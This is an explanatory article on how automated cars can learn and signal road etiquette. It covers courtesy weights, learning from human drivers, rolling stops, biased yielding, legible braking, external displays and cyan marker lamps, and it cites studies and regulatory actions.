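Suppose two cars meet where the road narrows. If the automated car goes first, it gets a payoff of 10 and the other driver gets 2. If it yields, it gets 6 and the other driver gets 9.

| Angle | Description | Utility of going | Utility of yielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | 5.7 | −2.1 | Go |
| 0° | Egoistic | 10 | 6 | Go |
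| 45° | Prosocial | 8.5 | 10.6 | Yield |
| 90° | Altruistic | 2 | 9 | Yield |

The two choices are equal when 4 cos θ = 7 sin θ, at an angle of about 30°. But this angle depends on how the engineers measure payoffs. If they double the scale for the other driver, so that 2 and 9 become 4 and 18, the choice changes at about 16°. An angle of 20° would make the car go first on the original scale and yield on the doubled one.

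The car can also estimate another driver's angle by predicting how that driver would move at several possible angles and choosing the one that best matches what the driver does. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 motorway merges recorded in human traffic. Compared with a model that ignored how drivers respond to each other, treating every driver as egoistic reduced the average squared error in predicted position by 5%, and continually updating each driver's angle reduced it by 25%. The 25% reduction corresponds to a fall of about 13% in the typical distance error.

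Better predictions could help a car turn across heavy traffic, where it might otherwise wait indefinitely. In one simulation, the automated car let two egoistic drivers pass and turned when a third slowed down for it. On a real road, a driver might slow down to look for an address. If the automated car misread this as generosity, it could turn across the driver's path.

### What has followed since 2025

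*Learn2Drive* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) also applied the angle to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. In simulations, changing the controller's priority from saving its own energy to helping traffic flow raised the average speed of the vehicles behind by at least 38%. This is a large benefit, but it concerns congestion, and the vehicles were following one another in a lane, so they did not have to settle who went first.

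Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, score how often a car violates other people's right of way. They object to judging drivers' characters from how they move, because a driver may be in a hurry for a good reason. In simulation, their system increased the shortest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8% and the average speed by 2.5%. Longer gaps give drivers more time to correct a mistake. But the system also included new methods for predicting intentions and searching for good decisions, so the gain can't be attributed to etiquette alone.

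*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five courtesy strategies and found that, in moderate and heavy traffic, egoistic vehicles kept traffic moving better than altruistic ones but were less safe. The simulated vehicles followed fixed rules, though, so the result provides little evidence about whether people would understand a courteous car.

### Courtesy to more than one person

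A car that is courteous to one driver can inconvenience another. Sun and colleagues simulated an automated car blocked in its lane, with another vehicle waiting behind it and a human driver approaching from the other direction. The automated car was courteous only to the human driver. With a high enough λ, it reversed to stop the waiting vehicle from pulling out into the human driver's way. They acknowledge that this may not be practical on a real road, and that a car can't always be courteous to everyone.

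The same problem arises in the narrow-road example. Suppose someone is following the automated car closely and would have to brake hard if it yielded, for a payoff of −5, but would be unaffected if it went. If the car adds this to the oncoming driver's payoff, yielding is worth 6 cos θ + 4 sin θ, and the car switches from going to yielding at about 63° instead of 30°. At 45°, a car that considers only the oncoming driver would yield, while one that considers both people would go.

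Adding up payoffs can still hide a danger, because a large benefit to one person can outweigh a serious risk to another. Hard limits prevent this for the vehicles they protect, but RSS gives little protection to a car that brakes suddenly out of courtesy. It makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance, and lets the car in front brake at any rate up to *B*. An automated car could obey RSS, brake at 8 metres per second squared to let a pedestrian cross, and be hit from behind by a driver following one second back. To prevent this, its planner would also have to check the gap behind before offering to stop, and either brake early and gently or keep going if the gap is too short. If the pedestrian has already stepped out, the car must brake anyway.

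## Learning etiquette from human behaviour

A driving system can learn etiquette from people in three main ways, so engineers don't have to choose every rule and weight by hand. The table shows what each way needs and produces, using the example of a car that reaches a four-way stop at almost the same moment as another.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Recordings of drivers at junctions | A planner that does what those drivers would probably have done |
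| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recordings, plus a list of things drivers may care about | A weight for each item, for a planner to use |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulator and a reward for good driving | A planner that earns a high reward in the simulator |

### Copying what drivers did

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo research model that learns by imitation. The model takes in the last five seconds of a scene: the shape of the road, the traffic lights, and each road user's position, direction, speed and size. It then produces the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, one small step at a time. Each step depends on what all eight have done so far, so the model can represent one car edging forward and another holding back in response.

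At every step, the model assigns a probability to each movement in a fixed list. Training raises the probability *p* of the movement that the road user made, by minimising the average of −log *p*. Suppose that in 100 recordings of a near-tie at a four-way stop, the later driver waited in 80 and went first in 20. The average is lowest when the model gives waiting a probability of 80% and going first 20%, matching the recordings. The car must still choose one. It will wait every time if it always picks the likelier movement, which the recorded drivers did not do, but if it picks at random in those proportions, it will sometimes go first for no reason.

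A planner that imitates human drivers can learn customs that nobody wrote down. With enough examples of human driving at junctions, it would probably learn to go at the same time as a car whose turn it is, without an engineer having to add an exception to the legal order.

### Working out what drivers want

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the costs that would explain the recordings. A common version assumes that drivers usually choose the path with the lowest cost, and that the probability of a path is proportional to *e*^(−*J*), where *J* is its total cost.

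Suppose that at the four-way stop, waiting would delay the later driver by 3 seconds, and going first would delay the other driver by 2 seconds. If each second of the later driver's own delay carries a penalty of 1 and each second of the other driver's delay carries a penalty of *w*, the penalty is 3 for waiting and 2*w* for going first. If 90% of recorded drivers wait, *w* must be about 2.6. The planner can then use this weight in situations that the recordings don't contain. For example, if going first would delay the other driver by only 1 second, the same formula predicts that about 40% of drivers would wait.

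Sun and colleagues used this kind of inference to fit a courtesy weight to motorway lane changes, and Liu and colleagues also put Schwarting's work on social value orientation in this category.

However, several motives can explain the same behaviour. The 90% may have waited out of courtesy, because the law told them to, or because they feared a crash. A car that treats legal obedience as courtesy will behave correctly at this junction but perhaps badly at one with no signs. The method can also misclassify an error as a preference, since a driver who misjudges an approaching car's speed looks like one who doesn't mind risk.

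### Practising in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, the software observes the state of the scene, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It repeats this many times and gradually favours actions that lead to more reward. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain a common design in which a second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward *V* from each state. An action becomes more likely if its advantage is positive:

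*A* = *r* + γ*V*(new state) − *V*(old state),

where *r* is the immediate reward and γ, at most 1, discounts the future. Suppose the car is stuck at the four-way stop and the critic's estimate is −5. The car edges forward, loses 1 point for the second that passes, and the other driver visibly holds back, which lifts the estimate to −1. With γ at 1, the advantage is 3, so the car will edge forward more often. It has found a useful signal without copying anyone.

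The simulated drivers' behaviour affects what the car learns. If going out of turn earns 3 points for the time saved and a collision loses 1,000, pushing in gains 2 points on average when other drivers brake in time in 99.9% of cases, but loses 7 when they do so in 99%. A car trained with simulated drivers who are slightly too alert would therefore learn to push in. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and their list of unsolved problems includes limited variety of behaviour and the gap between simulation and the road.

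The reward can also be a score learned from human ratings. People watch pairs of clips and pick the one with better driving, and a model learns a score for each clip such that the chance of preferring clip A to clip B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−(score A − score B))). If 75% prefer A, its score is about 1.1 higher. Raters can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether a pause looked hesitant. But ratings are better evidence about manners than about safety, because raters can't tell from a clip that a manoeuvre which went smoothly would end in a collision one time in 1,000.

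### What companies disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that learns by imitation and by reinforcement learning in simulation. Large "teacher" models learn to generate driving paths, and smaller "student" models that can run in a car learn from the teachers. Another model, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches recordings of its driverless cars for poor driving. The company then generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result in simulation. The post does not give the terms of the reward or their weights, so outsiders can't tell how much other road users' time counts in the reward.

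Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving its cars, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. This could affect etiquette, because if the cars hesitate too long at four-way stops and the Critic doesn't flag it, later versions will train partly on that hesitation.

Other companies go further and rely on a single network from sensors to steering. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and reports Waymo's view that such systems alone could not meet its safety standard. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start. According to Teslarati, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defended the single network with an example close to etiquette, briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and wrote that robots trained on human data pick up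 values "aligned with what humans value."

Companies disclose even less about how human-like their simulated road users are. Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, and other companies publish nothing similar, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). But the score measures how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road, so a simulator could score well and still contain pedestrians who are more patient than real ones.

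### Measuring what is normal

To check whether a car drives normally, researchers must first measure normal driving. Toyota's safety research centre and Mcity, a University of Michigan research centre, tried to do this for roadmanship, their term for driving without creating hazards and responding well to those that others create. In *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022) used a public webcam above a junction in Jackson, Wyoming, where drivers turning left on a flashing yellow light must find a gap in oncoming traffic. Software converted the images into an overhead view and located each vehicle. When a turning car reached the waiting line, the researchers recorded the distance to the next oncoming car and whether the driver turned in front of it.

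The dataset contains more than 5,000 decisions to accept or reject a gap, about 2,000 of them made on snowy days and none at night. Rejected gaps matter as much as accepted ones because a driver who would take a 5-second gap will also take a 9-second one, so accepted gaps alone make drivers look more cautious than they are.

In Jackson, distance correctly predicted whether drivers would accept a gap in 89.8% of cases and time in 83.3%, although researchers had generally assumed that drivers judge gaps by time. Drivers who crept forward instead of stopping tended to accept shorter gaps, but snow and the length of the wait made no noticeable difference. Across more than 22,000 decisions at roundabouts, time was as good a predictor as distance. Peng and colleagues suggest that drivers can judge the speed of a car crossing their view, while a car coming straight at them only seems to grow larger.

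If that is right, drivers' behaviour at this junction partly reflects a limit of human eyesight. Suppose drivers accept any gap of 60 metres. An oncoming car covers that distance in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h, but in 2.7 seconds at 80 km/h. A planner that copied the drivers would also accept the dangerous 2.7-second gap, even though its sensors can measure the oncoming car's speed.

There is also no single normal gap. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites 1,573 observations from California in which the 15th percentile of accepted gaps was 4.1 seconds, the median 6 and the 80th percentile 8.6. In the paper's simulation, an automated car that turned into a gap of less than 5 seconds collided with the oncoming car. Many of the Californian drivers managed with shorter gaps, presumably because they turned faster or the oncoming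 driver slowed down. A planner that copies their gaps may therefore cause a collision if it turns more slowly or the oncoming driver does not slow down.

Peng and colleagues want automated cars to become statistically indistinguishable from human drivers. Their study measured gaps at one junction and a few roundabouts, but did not test whether cars using the results would crash less. Lenneman, of Toyota, said in Mcity's *Designing AVs to be safe, courteous starts with understanding how people think* (2022) that the study covered "just the smallest sliver of scenarios".

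### What people do and what they ought to do

Human drivers often roll slowly past a stop sign when the junction looks empty. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a rolling-stop function in some cars with its driver-assistance system, then called Full Self-Driving Beta. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had enabled the function, visibility was good, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then recalled 53,822 cars to disable the function. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by it.

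At 5.6 mph, a car that brakes hard stops within about half a metre, so rolling through an empty junction is not very dangerous. However, the car may wrongly classify a junction as empty, and a full stop gives it more time to detect a cyclist it missed.

The recall report describes a designed function with fixed conditions, which Tesla could switch off. A planner trained on ordinary drivers could learn the same habit without those conditions, and its engineers would have to train it out. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same system, and the regulator again cited incomplete stops among its examples (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about an assertive mode called Mad Max. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relays reports of Teslas speeding and failing to stop at stop signs. Such reports can't show whether the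 software learned this behaviour from drivers or Tesla's engineers chose it.

Sometimes the lawful behaviour is the unusual one. The British Highway Code tells drivers who turn into a side road to give way to pedestrians waiting to cross it. Only 31% of drivers did so in an observational study at London junctions that *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) cites. A car that copied them faithfully would ignore the rule more than two-thirds of the time. (Whether law should override custom in such cases is a question for regulators as well as engineers.)

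Drivers may also yield less to Black pedestrians than to White ones. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three Black and three White men cross a street in Portland, Oregon, in 88 trials. Twice as many cars passed the Black men as the White men before one yielded, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

Later results are less uniform. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, ran a larger experiment in the same city, with women as well as men. Before the city painted a crosswalk at the site, a car stopped in 60 of 319 trials, and race made no clear difference. Afterwards a car stopped in nearly all trials, but the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones. Average waiting times did not differ by race. Drivers also stopped closer to Black pedestrians,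 staying behind the stop line in 29% of trials with Black men and 52% with White men. The data on Black women are the weakest, because only one took part in the second phase. In a Las Vegas experiment with one Black and one White woman, drivers at a crosswalk in a high-income area yielded slightly more often to the Black woman while she waited at the kerb, 55% against 47%, according to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017). Once the women were in the road, where the danger is greater, drivers there were less likely to yield to the Black woman.

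Whether a planner can copy this bias depends partly on its inputs. The model that Baniodeh and colleagues trained receives a pedestrian's position, speed and size, but not skin colour, though it could still learn to yield less in certain neighbourhoods. Camera images can show skin colour, so a network that uses them could learn the bias directly. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested general-purpose language and vision-language models as drivers. Every model's decisions to yield varied with pedestrians' personal characteristics, but the pattern differed between models. One yielded more often to people with lighter skin. These models are not robotaxi planners, so the result shows a risk but does not establish how any company's cars behave.

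Kahn and colleagues suggest that people who wait longer may take more risks when they cross. If so, an automated car that copied human drivers' unequal yielding would also reproduce some of the resulting danger.

### Why copying fails in rare situations

Imitation works best in situations that are common in the recordings, but a planner's own mistakes can put it in situations that are rare there. Suppose the car at the four-way stop halts a metre too far forward. Good drivers rarely stop there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The car's next movement is therefore less reliable, and it may creep further. Other drivers see its nose in the junction and think it is going.

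If a planner makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in ten seconds. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, it makes an average of 0.1 bad decisions in that time. If its first mistake makes every later decision wrong too, the average is about 5, and it grows roughly with the square of the time.

More data and larger models improve learned driving. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving and found that increasing the computing power for training improved both the model's predictions of recorded movements and its driving in simulation, where its mistakes affected what happened next. They suspect that driving models need especially large amounts of data because some kinds of driving are rare.

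Reinforcement learning addresses the problem more directly because the car practises recovering from its own errors, but the simulated road users must react to it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the traffic in a replayed recording as "completely indifferent to your actions". If the car stops too far forward, a replayed vehicle may drive straight through it. Waymo (2026) also generates artificial camera and lidar data for events such as a vehicle driving the wrong way, so that the car can practise situations missing from its logs. However, the people in these simulations behave as the simulator predicts, and recordings offer little evidence of how real people would behave in such situations.

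### Filtering the recordings

Developers can leave bad driving out of the training data. Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings of Waymo's safety drivers, who presumably stop at stop signs more reliably than the public. Ordinary drivers still appear in those recordings, and the researchers ran a preliminary study of whether learning from them could also improve the car's own driving.

When nearly every driver has a bad habit, filtering it out can leave the planner with few examples of the correct behaviour where it matters. If a developer removes every rolling stop, most of the remaining full stops may come from busy junctions, where cross traffic forced the driver to wait, and few from empty junctions, where people roll through. Unequal yielding is even harder to filter because no single recording shows it. A driver who fails to yield to one Black pedestrian may not have seen him,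 and the pattern appears only across many encounters. To find it, a developer has to test the trained planner with pedestrians who differ only in appearance.

### Hard limits over a learned planner

A second remedy is to let the planner learn freely and check each path before the car follows it. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and rejects any that fail. Such a check can prevent rolling stops by requiring a speed of zero at the line. The safety-distance formulas in the previous section could be used in the same way to reject paths that leave too small a gap.

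Waymo's low crash rates are consistent with the layer working well, but they reflect the whole system, and the company gives no figures for how often the layer overrides the planner. The layer also has to recognise a situation before it can apply the right limit. Waymo's cars were still driving into coned-off freeway lanes in November 2026, almost a year after the company had described the layer. Legal limits also don't correct a car that repeatedly fails to offer a courtesy the law doesn't require.

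### Moving to another city

Peng and colleagues expect good roadmanship to vary between cities, states and countries, so a planner that has learned well in one place may be wrong in another. Fine-tuning, which means training the planner further on local recordings, could help, but the planner may learn local faults as well as local customs. A car tuned to London would learn when drivers flash their headlights to let someone out, but also that most of them ignore pedestrians at side roads.

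The public evidence for fine-tuning is thin. NHTSA found that several Teslas using the company's driver-assistance system had broken traffic rules at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. This shows that a company can correct its cars' behaviour at one known location, but not that retraining them on a city's drivers makes them safer. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a readiness review with twelve acceptance criteria, which the company repeats before entering a new area. Such a review can reveal that the cars' driving doesn't suit local traffic, but it doesn't correct the driving.

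Even perfect knowledge of how local drivers treat one another may not be enough, because they can treat an automated car differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared how closely drivers cut in front of Waymo's cars and human-driven ones. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo's cars and 9.57 metres for the others, and a difference remained when the researchers matched the speeds. The effect size is small, and the roads and lanes that Waymo's cars use might explain part of it. But if drivers do cut in closer to automated cars, a planner trained only on how people treat one another will predict larger gaps than it gets.

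## How an automated vehicle can show what it will do

An automated vehicle's decision to yield helps a pedestrian only once she can recognize it. The vehicle can make its plan obvious early by the way it moves. It can also signal its status or intent with external lights, text, symbols or sounds. Researchers often call these displays external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs).

### Legible motion

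Motion is legible if an observer can infer its goal early. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa worked out the idea for robot arms in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). Suppose an arm has to pick up one of two cups side by side. The most efficient movement goes straight to the cup, but for much of the way the arm seems to be heading for the other one. If the arm swings a little wide, away from the wrong cup, an observer can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for, although the arm travels further.

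In simplified form, they score a movement by

*L* = Σ *f*ₜ*P*ₜ / Σ *f*ₜ,

where *P*ₜ is the probability that an observer gives to the true goal after watching up to time *t*, and the weight *f*ₜ is larger at the start of the movement than at the end.

Suppose that at some point on the approach to a crossing, 80% of drivers who will yield have slowed below 40 km/h, compared with 5% of those who will drive on. If a pedestrian initially considers yielding and driving on equally likely, then for a car below 40 km/h, the probability that it will yield is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. For a car still going 40 km/h or faster, the probability is only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.95), or 17%. A car that yields but brakes late therefore looks at first like one that won't stop.

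If the weights for four successive seconds are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the late-braking car scores 34% when it gives her probabilities of 17%, 17%, 60% and 99%. An early-braking car that gives her probabilities of 60%, 94%, 98% and 99% scores 82%. She is equally sure of both cars by the last second, but she has to wait longer to be sure of the late-braking one.

### Braking as a signal

A planner that minimised only the car's delay would hold the car's speed as long as possible and then brake as hard as comfort allowed. The table compares two cars that approach at 50 km/h and stop at the same line. It assumes a pedestrian notices the braking once a car has slowed by 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). Times start when each car is 48 metres from the line.

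| | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line when braking starts | 48 m | 24 m |
| Braking starts | 0 s | 1.7 s |
| Pedestrian notices | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Distance from the line at that moment | 30 m | 15 m |
| Car stops | 6.9 s | 5.2 s |

The car that brakes more gently starts to signal 1.7 seconds sooner. Because hard braking is easier to notice once it begins, she notices the gentle braking only about 1 second sooner, but the car is then twice as far away as the hard-braking car would be when she noticed it.

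The extra distance matters if she has misread the braking. Suppose the car is slowing only to park just beyond her, and she steps out as soon as she notices the braking. From 30 metres, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can still stop for her if its driver or software responds within about 1.9 seconds. From 15 metres, it has to respond within 0.6 seconds.

Early braking doesn't always delay the car. Suppose the pedestrian steps out one second after noticing the car slowing and takes four seconds to clear the lane. The car that brakes early and gently is still barely rolling when she clears its lane at 6.5 seconds, so it can speed up again. The other car stands still for more than two seconds and can't go until 7.5 seconds.

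*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) covers 31 experiments, and the results from those that varied how the car braked were consistent. Early braking showed pedestrians that the car would give way, made them more comfortable and led them to start crossing sooner relative to the moment the car stopped. One experiment suggested that a car which yields early and slowly may not have to stop at all. These results concern understanding, comfort and time. The experiments can't show how many collisions early braking would prevent, because people in a headset can't get hurt and most of the cars followed a fixed braking curve whatever the pedestrian did.

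A car that slowed early for everybody near a kerb would send many false signals, because some of those people are waiting for a bus. Early braking works best when the software already has good evidence that someone wants to cross.

### Stopping short, edging forward and moving sideways

A car can also make it clear that it has stopped for people on a crossing by halting several metres back, since a car that rolls up to the edge could be about to go. *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020) cites a field study in which pedestrians showed their discomfort by staring at vehicles that came too close.

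Stopping short also lets people see past the car. On a street with several lanes, this can prevent a crash in which one driver waves a pedestrian across and another hits her in the next lane. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing in front of a stopped car, with her head 1 metre short of its far side, and a driver is approaching in the next lane, seated 2 metres beyond that side. If the car has stopped 1 metre from her path, she and the driver can't see each other until the driver is 3 metres from her path. If it has stopped 6 metres back, they can see each other when the driver is 18 metres away, which is enough distance to stop from 30 km/h if the driver reacts within a second and brakes hard. The US Federal Highway Administration estimates that signs and markings used to get drivers to stop further back reduce pedestrian crashes by up to 25%. This is rare evidence about crashes rather than people's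 impressions, but the drivers were human, and the benefit probably comes more from better sight lines than from a clearer signal.

In a 2016 field study by Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues, a driver hid inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat. *Gentlemen on the Road* reports that pedestrians rarely looked at the vehicle until it approached aggressively without slowing. A car that edges forward a few centimetres at a four-way stop may be taking its turn or only getting a better view for its sensors, and people nearby have to guess which. It can make the difference clearer by creeping very slowly when it only needs to see and moving off firmly when it is taking its turn. If it edges out and then stops again, it gives people two opposite signals within seconds.

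A car's sideways position matters most where two cars meet at a narrow gap, such as the space beside a parked van. Li (2025), in *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, lists it among the cues that human drivers use when formal rules don't settle who goes first. A car that moves towards the kerb leaves room and appears to be giving way, while one that moves towards the centre line appears to be coming through. In a 2021 driving simulator study, Michael Rettenmaier, David Dinkel and Klaus Bengler found that oncoming drivers passed through a bottleneck sooner when the automated car also moved to the edge of the road to yield.

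This may be because a car approaching head-on mostly appears to grow, rather than move sideways, to a driver waiting beyond the van. If the car is 40 metres away at 30 km/h and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, after one second it is 1 metre further back than it would otherwise have been, which changes its apparent width by about a tenth of a degree. If it instead shifts half a metre towards the kerb, it moves across the driver's view by almost nine times that angle.

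### What external displays add

Designers have tried text, symbols, light bars, images projected onto the road, sounds and even robotic eyes. The simplest objection to all of them is that a vehicle's movement already shows what it will do, which is how people usually read each other on the road. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which displays shortened a crossing by about 1 second, and notes that this arguably isn't enough to justify the cost. On the other side, *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes people as judging from movement first and then looking for confirmation, especially in ambiguous situations. If the driver's seat is empty, there is no driver to give that confirmation.

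Displays on a car can change when people feel safe to cross. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (2019), De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues put 28 people in a virtual street and asked them to hold down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Some cars had no display, and others had a brake light on the front, a moving light bar, a smiley or the word "WALK". All four displays made people feel safe for more of a yielding car's approach, but they made no difference when the car didn't yield. Participants had to learn what the lights and the smiley meant, but they understood the text at once.

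*Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) tracked people's eye movements as they watched video clips. In each clip, a car appeared 80 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h, and after 3 seconds it either began to slow or kept going. The car's movement influenced people's decisions most. A flashing pedestrian icon on a yielding car helped them decide faster and with less visual effort. A text label that only identified the car as automated had no significant effect on their decisions, but they looked at it more often and for longer.

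Paying more attention to an automated car can be dangerous for pedestrians if the threat is elsewhere. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) compared no display, a display that came on at a fixed distance, and one that came on only when the software inferred that the pedestrian wanted to cross. The fixed-distance display helped people understand the car, but it also drew their eyes away from other traffic. People paid more attention to their surroundings when there was no display. The selective display gave the best results overall, although it came on in only 17 of 32 trials in the scenario designed to test safety. But it may not come on for someone who wants to cross if the software fails to detect their intention.

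A display can add less while the car is still far away. By a common rule for road signs, letters need to be about 2.5 centimetres high for every 9 metres of reading distance. Text readable at 48 metres, where the gentler car in the table starts to brake, would have to be about 13 centimetres high. A word that size might fit across a bumper, but few roofs have room for it. Lights are visible from further away, but people have to learn what they mean.

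The wording also matters. "STOPPING" describes only the car's own plan, whereas "WALK" is an instruction, so the car would first have to detect that every other lane is safe, as a driver would have to check before waving somebody across. People may also mistake a message that the car won't yield for one that it will. To avoid this, the 2024 review cites a recommendation to use displays only when it is safe to cross.

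### When the display and the movement disagree

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a car's display wrongly signals that the car is yielding. Sixty people each faced 50 approaching cars in a room-sized simulator. The display normally came on only for a car that was yielding, either 1 second before the car began to brake or 1 second after. In two trials, the display came on but the car didn't slow. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants walked onto the road. Whether the display had come on before or after braking in earlier trials made no significant difference.

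Dey, Matviienko and colleagues reached a more reassuring result in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians* (2021), which combined a display with several ways of braking. The display helped most when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave some doubt. When the display and the car's movement contradicted each other, people relied on the movement.

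The two findings conflict less than they seem to. People who have seen a display work dozens of times have good reason to believe it, and the participants who stepped out had just had that experience. People who live where robotaxis drive would have it every day. Seeing a display fail once may not stop them from trusting it too much. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes a virtual-reality experiment with 18 people, in which one group saw faulty displays. Trust fell sharply after an error but recovered quickly.

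Even a very reliable display could therefore cause some collisions. Suppose a fleet meets a million pedestrians a week and wrongly shows "STOPPING" to one in 100,000. If 35% of those ten people step out, three or four a week will walk in front of a car that isn't stopping. The car would probably detect most of them and brake in time. But the display would reduce collisions overall only if it prevented more than it caused, and none of these experiments measured how many it would prevent.

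A display can also be right when it comes on and wrong a moment later, because the planner may yield, wait, and then switch to driving on when it detects nobody crossing. The driverless car that set off just as the waving family stepped out would have been more dangerous with a lit "STOPPING" sign. Engineers can avoid this by programming the planner so that, once the message is on, it may not move the car into the crossing until the people there have cleared it or the message has been off long enough for them to react.

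### Who the message is for

A driver usually directs a wave or a nod at a particular person, but everybody ahead of a car can see a lit word on its front. If the car slows for a woman at a crossing, a man 15 metres further down the road may read the same message and step out, although the car will be moving again by the time it reaches him. A cyclist waiting to turn across the car's path may make the same mistake.

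In 2024 Waymo began showing different messages in different directions on its cars' roof domes. When a car yields to someone on foot, the people in front see a moving pattern of white and grey blocks, and drivers behind see a yellow pedestrian symbol. The symbol could help with the rear-end crashes discussed earlier, because drivers who can't see the pedestrian can tell from it why the car stopped. To test this, researchers would need to compare struck-from-behind crashes with and without the symbol, but the federal crash database has no field for what a roof display was showing.

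Robotic eyes are another way to address one person. Chang, Toda and colleagues at the University of Tokyo fitted a small cart with a pair that could look at the pedestrian or away. In their 2022 virtual-reality experiment with 18 people, the eyes reduced dangerous crossings. With five people on a kerb, though, the person in the middle might not be able to tell whether the eyes are looking at them or at a neighbour, because two people half a metre apart, seen from a car 20 metres away, are separated by an angle of less than one and a half degrees.

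A car's movement has the same weakness, since everyone can see it slow down. But its speed and distance, unlike a lit word, let each person judge whether it will stop before reaching them.

### Lamps that mark a car as automated

A marker lamp shows only that software is driving. These lamps are usually turquoise, also called cyan or blue-green, because no ordinary vehicle lamp uses that colour. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its guidelines for them in 2019 and revised them in December 2025. Regulators use SAE's levels of automation to decide which cars may have the lamps. Level 2 is driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, the software does all the driving in at least some conditions, but at Level 3 a person must take over when prompted.

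On 23 October 2026, the US regulator NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers fit four to eight steady cyan lamps, which could be on only while nobody in the vehicle is expected to watch the road, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor*. The agency said a shared signal may help people recognise how a vehicle is operating, but it hadn't quantified any safety benefit and had too little information to make the lamps compulsory. Comments were due by 25 November. All the lamps would have to switch on and off together, and companies couldn't add cyan strips along the body, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025.

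In Europe the lamps are still being tested. German authorities have allowed Mercedes to use them in tests across the country until July 2028, according to Interia's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie*. A common rule would come from the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations for Europe, Japan and many other countries. The forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, but the one for lamps is still a draft. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft specification from a group of lighting experts, would require lamps at the front and rear and ban manual switching. It would limit a front lamp to 300 candela by day and 125 after dark.

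China has gone furthest both in adopting automated-driving lamps and in banning them. Hundreds of thousands of cars with blue-green lamps were on the road there by the summer of 2026. The national lighting standard allows only white, red and amber, and since 27 July newly certified passenger cars may not have the lamps, according to Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026). Most of the cars that had them were Level 2, which means a person was still responsible for driving, so a pedestrian who thought the lamp meant software was in charge would usually have been wrong. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that other road users also complained that some lamps were too bright or sat at eye level.

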